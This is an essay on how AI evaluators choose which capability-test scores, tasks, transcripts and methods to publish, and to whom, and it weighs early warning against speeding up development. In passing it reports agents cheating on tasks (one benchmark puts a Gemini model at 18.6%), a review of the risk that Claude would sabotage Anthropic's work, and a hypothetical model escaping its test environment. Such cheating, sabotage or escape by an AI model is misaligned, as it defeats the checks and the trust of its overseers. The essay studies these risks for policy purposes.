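
Agents are no longer neglected. Leading developers train and sell them, and investors fund companies that work only on agents. By Christiano's reasoning, speeding up an area that already attracts heavy investment means less of the lost time is recovered later, so *r* for agents has probably fallen toward zero. It may be negative, because agents now do part of the research that produces their successors, and a better agent today can help to build the next one sooner. If *r* is zero, each day of acceleration loses a full day and none of it is recovered, so the value of later days can't offset the loss.

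A crowded field is also harder to speed up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detailed report on agents would have sped up development by 10 days in 2023, but a quarter of those days would have been regained later, each counting double. The same report now would speed up development by 2 days, with none regained. The net loss falls from 5 days to 2, even though each day of acceleration now does twice as much net harm. The case for publishing can therefore remain strong, but it depends more on the value of the warning than it did under Christiano's central guesses, where acceleration did no net harm.

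### Whether the warnings moved policy

Christiano expected information about capabilities to affect policy more than investment. So far the most explicit reaction has come from an investor, Sequoia. The White House's pressure on Anthropic to limit access to Mythos is closer to what he expected, but it is unclear how much of that pressure was due to published tests, since officials could also ask Anthropic directly.

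The 80,000 Hours interviewer describes METR's research as very widely read in policy circles, but being widely read matters less than changing a decision. In the same interview, Cotra describes two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as mainly about making companies more transparent. She doesn't claim that any benchmark result led to them.

Cotra herself now doubts that benchmarks alone will lead anyone to sound the alarm. Models reach the top of one set of tests, researchers write a harder set, and a perfect score still doesn't show that a system could threaten the world. She would be more convinced if companies saw AI speeding up their own discoveries, but she calls this a very late signal. Open Philanthropy had noted a similar difficulty in its call. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptical and worried participants made the same predictions about benchmark scores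 and still disagreed about the danger. Open Philanthropy hoped that harder and more realistic tasks would narrow the disagreement.

A former evaluator who built one of METR's test tasks thinks the harm from faster progress now outweighs the benefit of earlier warning, and is "less proud" of having worked on general capability evaluations. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, the evaluator's essay, compares METR's time horizon trend to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which chip companies came to treat as a schedule they had to keep. The essay argues that METR's trend likewise helps cause the progress it predicts, even if no developer trains on METR's tasks. It adds that because the trend is now well known, evaluators should say whom a new measurement is meant to inform and what those people will do with it.

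Someone who worked on METR's chart replied that, if the comparison were right, one would expect AI companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers to choose models by time horizon, and company plans to include targets such as 16 hours by the next quarter. This argument doesn't rule out a weaker effect on investors. But Rein says METR measures software engineering partly because developers were already interested in it, which suggests that the chart did not give them the goal.

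The essay's demand for a named audience is reasonable, but it is too early to say that everyone has been warned. Rein says that even METR's staff disagree about how good current systems are, and that METR wants to understand why AI tools failed to speed up software developers in its own trial while benchmark scores kept rising. Another point on the time-horizon chart would do little to settle either question, but a new trial of how much AI speeds up working researchers might help.

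## Choosing what to publish, to whom and when

An evaluator who wants to warn people without speeding up development can, for example, release a score but keep the tasks private, or send a full report to a government and a short one to everyone else. The best choice may differ for the score, the tasks, the transcripts and the elicitation method.

### What each release gives away

A transcript is the full record of what a model read, wrote and did during an attempt. The table shows how each kind of release could speed up development and what outsiders lose if the evaluator withholds it.

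| Release | How it could speed up development | What outsiders lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Rivals and investors learn how far a model has come | They can't follow the trend or judge whether the developer's decision fits the evidence |
| Tasks and grader | Developers can train on them or use them to measure weekly progress | They can't check that the test measures the danger, or run it on other models |
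| Transcripts | Developers can train weaker models to imitate the successful attempts | They can't see the cheating, refusals or broken tools behind a score |
| Elicitation method | Users and developers of similar models can draw out the same ability | They can't tell a weak model from a half-hearted test |
| News that a model crossed a capability threshold | Doubters learn that the ability is possible | They can't prepare, or check that the promised safeguards are in place |

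Supporters of openness argue that outsiders can judge a test only if the developer publishes its methods. Other developers can then adopt the good tests, and anyone can compare the results with the developer's decisions. These supporters accept that some tasks contain dangerous information, and that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. In those cases they would share the tasks privately with governments, evaluators and other developers, and publish a small, roughly random sample with transcripts.

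Transcripts of failed attempts are a lower-risk part of such a sample. They are less useful for training, because a model learns most easily by imitating successes, as the small agent trained on biology questions did. They also let readers notice when a model refused to answer or a tool stopped working, making the score too low.

### Private tasks and small samples

The testing company Gray Swan keeps its tasks private and publishes its results. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 17 benchmarks and had a report on each of 78 models. Developers can see how their models compare, but can't download the tasks or run them every week during training.

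Many of Gray Swan's scores are also safe for developers to compete on. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. If Google tries to catch up, its models should cheat less. An evaluator who publishes attack-skill scores the same way invites developers to compete on dangerous skills, even if the tasks stay private.

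Secrecy is also hard to maintain. An evaluator that tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the tasks there, so it needs the developer to promise not to keep them. Shevlane and colleagues advise evaluators to check that held-out tests don't overlap much with the tasks used in training.

The main drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. Publishing a random sample partly solves this problem. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and 10% are faulty. If the evaluator publishes 20 at random, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is about 89%, so a careful reader would probably learn that the test has a problem. The sample is much less useful for training than the full test. If each doubling of the number of tasks brings the same improvement, a developer that already has 100 similar tasks gains about a sixth as much from the 20 as it would from all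 200.

The sample has to be random, because an evaluator who picks the tasks by hand can leave out the bad ones. Publishing a sample is a poor option if a program generates the tasks, since a few examples may be enough for someone to write the same program.

### What ARC Evals withheld in 2023

ARC Evals, the team that became METR, was cautious about what it published from its first tests of AI agents. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports how four agents did on 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's login details with a fake email. (The student had agreed to take part, and the team intercepted the emails.) The paper links to full task specifications and explains the agents' general design, but the team did not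 publish the agents' code. Christiano noted in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that it did not publish the transcripts either.

The published tasks were not very useful for training because a person had to set up each one, watch the agent and decide whether it had succeeded. Running thousands of attempts would have taken a developer a lot of staff time.

Withholding the code seems to have made little difference. Soon afterwards, an outsider built a similar agent using GPT-4 and ran it on a laptop. According to *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, it completed every task that ARC's agents had, and also set up a Bitcoin wallet, which they had not managed. It did slightly worse on one of the harder tasks, and its builder didn't attempt three others. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether ARC's designs would have helped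 with difficult work.

Before deciding whether to publish an agent's code, other evaluators can run the same check by asking a competent colleague who hasn't seen the code to build an agent for the same tasks. If the colleague matches the results within a week, keeping the code secret probably delays others by about a week. If the colleague fails, the method may contain something new, and there is more reason to withhold it.

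By 2026 the team had changed its practice. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) describes its agents as public and says it eventually publishes much of its work on methods, tasks and infrastructure. When it tests an unreleased model, it makes a copy of the agent code that only the people working on that evaluation can see.

Developers still disagree about whether to publish elicitation methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from an industry body, reports that many experts wanted to publish them but that there was no consensus. The brief suggests publishing either the number of hours spent on elicitation or general principles, such as the use of tools, and sharing the rest only with trusted experts. Rivals gain almost nothing from knowing the hours, but a reader who learns that the evaluators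 spent one afternoon on elicitation knows not to trust a low score.

### Reporting only that a model crossed a threshold

Shevlane and colleagues suggest a policy for what developers could tell each other. A developer would report that its model had passed certain dangerous capability thresholds, and wait until deployment to share more. The thresholds could be high, so that rivals didn't learn the details of each other's progress. Developers would report unexpected or important alignment problems promptly. They would describe how they trained the model only in general terms, unless a particular class of training methods was causing the problem.

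Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold hides how close a race is. If two models score 78 and 81 on a test with a threshold of 75, each developer learns that the other has crossed, but not that only 3 points separate them. In race models, a gap that small can make rivals reckless. But if the threshold is 80, only one developer reports a crossing, and its 3-point lead may look much larger than it is.

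The policy doesn't stop rivals from learning that a capability is feasible, because the announcement alone is enough to remove their doubt. It also gives outsiders no early warning, because they hear nothing while a model's score climbs from 20 to 74. A safety buffer could fix the second problem if developers also reported when a model reached a lower warning level.

A developer should usually publish more when it says its model has not crossed a threshold than when it says the model has. The Frontier Model Forum's brief attributes this argument to some experts. After a crossing, researchers may choose to publish only the overall level of risk. The same rule makes sense for limiting acceleration, because rivals learn little from a detailed account of a model's failures. Outsiders need that account to check that weak elicitation didn't cause the low score.

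Once a model is on sale, customers can test it themselves, so publishing its score gives away little. But waiting until then to publish has drawbacks, because the company may already be using the model for its own research and thieves may already be trying to steal it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment does not adequately manage the risk. Waiting would also lengthen the lag that makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

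### Sharing in confidence

The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts information about biology tests by audience. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main results, the limitations and some harmless example tasks. Trusted networks would also get full threat models, detailed methods and detailed analysis. Private datasets and details of a model's specific weaknesses would go only to people who need them to make decisions. Developers could share a weakness more widely once they had fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

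These tiers deal with misuse and work less well against acceleration, because the trusted networks include other AI developers. Those developers are unlikely to make a bioweapon, but they are the organisations most able to train on a good set of tasks. Sharing tasks privately with other developers, as some supporters of openness would, has the same problem. An evaluator worried about acceleration should give rivals tasks only if they agree not to train on them, or should test the rivals' models itself.

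METR has tried confidential access on a larger scale. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR's published review (2026) commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version, so readers got an independent opinion on the omissions without seeing the sensitive text.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence went into the public one, but METR says that none had editorial control. METR also says that, except where noted in the public report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

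The arrangement depends on the companies' cooperation, so an evaluator may hesitate to offend them. It can also be slow. METR published its reviews of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports on May 8 and November 5, roughly two to three months after the reports. A review this late is useful for checking a company's reasoning, but of limited use for stopping a rival from secretly racing ahead.

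Every extra organisation with access is also another place where secrets can leak. METR refers to unreleased models by animal codenames and trains its staff to handle awkward questions, because even confirming that they don't have access to a model can give something away. Its policy discourages staff from saying that no company is close to a certain ability, since a company could learn from this that it is ahead. METR (2026) still disclosed two near-misses that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake.

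Governments are a natural audience for warnings about dangerous capabilities, but they can also speed up the development of those capabilities. An official who learns in confidence that a model can break into hardened networks may want such a model for an intelligence agency. An evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting to a body whose job is safety testing, although the evaluator can't control whom that body tells.

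### Whether to force openness about internal models

Some people who worry about secret progress want rules requiring companies to publish internal measurements, let staff talk about how they use unreleased models, and give thousands of outside researchers monitored access to those models.

Critics reply that this would speed up competitors. A rival could learn which research direction works, use the news to raise money, and train its own model on the better model's outputs. Training on outputs is the most worrying of these, because Anthropic has already accused Chinese companies of copying its released models this way.

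Supporters answer that a rule for every company has different effects from one company's decision to publish. They argue that insiders and investors mostly know what is happening already, while the public can dismiss rumours as hype. If companies had to share their discoveries, they might also invest less in making them, which could slow the field down. This effect is very uncertain, and even some supporters of openness don't put much weight on it.

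The disagreement is easier to settle separately for each kind of information than for openness as a whole. A statement that AI agents now complete a quarter of a company's research tasks could change what a legislator does, and gives a rival very little to copy. Access to the model is useful to safety researchers, but it gives a rival much more to copy. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to publish the measurements first, and limit model access to vetted evaluators.

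### A standard for reports

A developer that wants to be open may still leave out information that readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

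The checklist has 28 questions, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. They include:

- What result would show that the model has the ability, or that it doesn't?
- Which version of the model did the evaluators test, and which safeguards were active?
- How many times did they run the test, and how uncertain is the score?
- How well do people do on the same tasks?
- How long did the developer have to interpret the results before deployment?
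- Did anyone involved disagree about what the results meant?

A developer can answer almost all of these without helping a rival. The standard calls for one example task and the number of tasks, not the full set. The most likely exception is the description of elicitation. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the report.

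STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a complete report can still describe a bad test. The standard also includes predictions of how well models will do in the near future. These predictions would help people prepare, but investors could use them the way Sequoia used METR's trend.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three companies' model reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. It points out that several developers already give safety institutes many of the details, so the remaining question for those details is often how much to make public.

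### What the law requires

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates what a developer files from what it publishes (European Commission, 2025). The Commission says the chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies don't have to sign the code and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

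| Duty of companies that sign | When | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model and its risks | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report | Only what national security law requires them to remove |
| Send updates to the report | Within five business days of confirming an update; at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | The same |
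| Provide detailed descriptions of evaluations, results and the model's design | When the AI Office asks | The code gives no general right to redact |
| Publish a summary of the report | If and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce severe risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

The code requires only a high-level description of the results in the public summary, so a company does not have to publish its tasks, transcripts or elicitation methods. The code does not list acceleration as a reason for leaving something out, but in practice most information that would help a rival move faster is also commercially sensitive.

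The full report may be much more useful to a competitor than any benchmark. The code's examples of what to include are much more efficient architectures, new techniques for training across many sites, and scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models. The AI Office needs this information to anticipate new risks, but leaking it could speed up development far more than leaking a score.

The deadline is also late for anyone worried about internal use, because a company must file the report when it puts a model on the market. A company that uses an automated researcher only internally might not have to file a report on it for months.

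Developers in the United States should also check the transparency laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027), as well as Illinois SB 315. A state law may require a company to disclose something it can leave out of the EU summary.

### Two decisions, worked through

A hypothetical independent evaluator has built two tests. One is a cyber range that simulates a hospital's network, with a program that checks whether the attacker has taken control. The other has 40 unpublished research problems, such as making a small language model learn faster from the same data, with a program that measures the improvement. An unreleased model has just done very well on both. If both tests are harder and more realistic than any public test, the following choices seem best.

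| Choice | Cyber range | Test of automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Publish it, with the number of runs, the cost and the defences in place | Publish a broad level; give exact figures to governments and outside evaluators |
| Tasks and grader | Keep private, but let a second evaluator inspect them | Keep private, and publish examples based on old research questions |
| Transcripts | Publish excerpts after software makers fix any new flaws | Keep successful ones private; publish some failures |
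| Elicitation method | Publish the effort and tools, and the agent too if public ones do about as well | Publish the effort, but keep new agent designs private |
| Threshold crossing | Report it | Report it |
| Who hears first | Government testers, and makers of the affected software | Government testers, and evaluators working inside the company |
| When the public hears | After a short period for repairs, and no later than the model's release | Within weeks, even if the company never releases the model |

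#### The cyber range

The score is the easiest part to publish, because one more high score is unlikely to change leading developers' plans. Hospitals can use the score to decide how urgently to repair their systems. The AI Security Institute similarly reports how many runs succeeded, how long they took and what conditions made the range easier than a real network.

The range is more useful to developers than the score, particularly to small developers that can't build their own. It has a grader, anyone can reset it, and security experts would need months to copy it. But if nobody else sees the range, an error in it may go unnoticed, like the router setting that made Zero Energy easier than intended. Sharing the range with a second evaluator could help find such errors without giving everyone a training environment.

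Even after the best models solve the range every time, weaker models that solve it only some of the time could still learn from it. Publishing it at that point would therefore mostly help developers who are behind. This would spread existing capabilities more than speed up the development of new ones, but hospitals could still face more attackers.

Transcripts may contain attacks that work on real software. The evaluator should tell the software's makers and wait for a fix before publishing, as security researchers normally do. If the model breaks out of the test environment and causes a serious security breach, a developer that has signed the EU code must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved.

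#### The research test

Publishing a transcript from the research test could do harm that nobody can undo. If a model finds a better way to train language models, every developer that reads the transcript can use that method. Publishing the successful attempts would therefore speed up AI development even if nobody trained a model on them.

Publishing an exact score is also riskier for automated research than for the cyber range, because a small lead matters more and companies that learn they are almost level could race harder. A broad level, such as "completes most week-long research tasks under supervision", gives legislators the information they need without ranking the companies precisely. An evaluator checking whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace would still find exact scores useful, and could tell each company only whether the others were complying.

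Keeping secret that a model has crossed the automated research threshold would achieve little. OpenAI has announced its automated research intern, and Anthropic publishes the share of research that Claude leads, so rivals already believe that the ability is possible. Secrecy would also deprive outsiders of important information, because few of them can check these companies' claims. The result should be published before the model's release, because an automated researcher can speed up development while only its maker has access to it. A cyber model, by contrast, puts most hospitals in greater danger once criminals can use it or a similar one.

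Either set of answers could change with the contents of the test. If the cyber range used only well-known flaws and free practice machines, the evaluator could publish all of it and lose little. The same is true of a research test made from old Kaggle competitions, since MLE-bench already provides 75 of them with graders. But if the research problems came from a leading company's own unsolved work, competitors could learn from the titles alone what that company considers worth trying.
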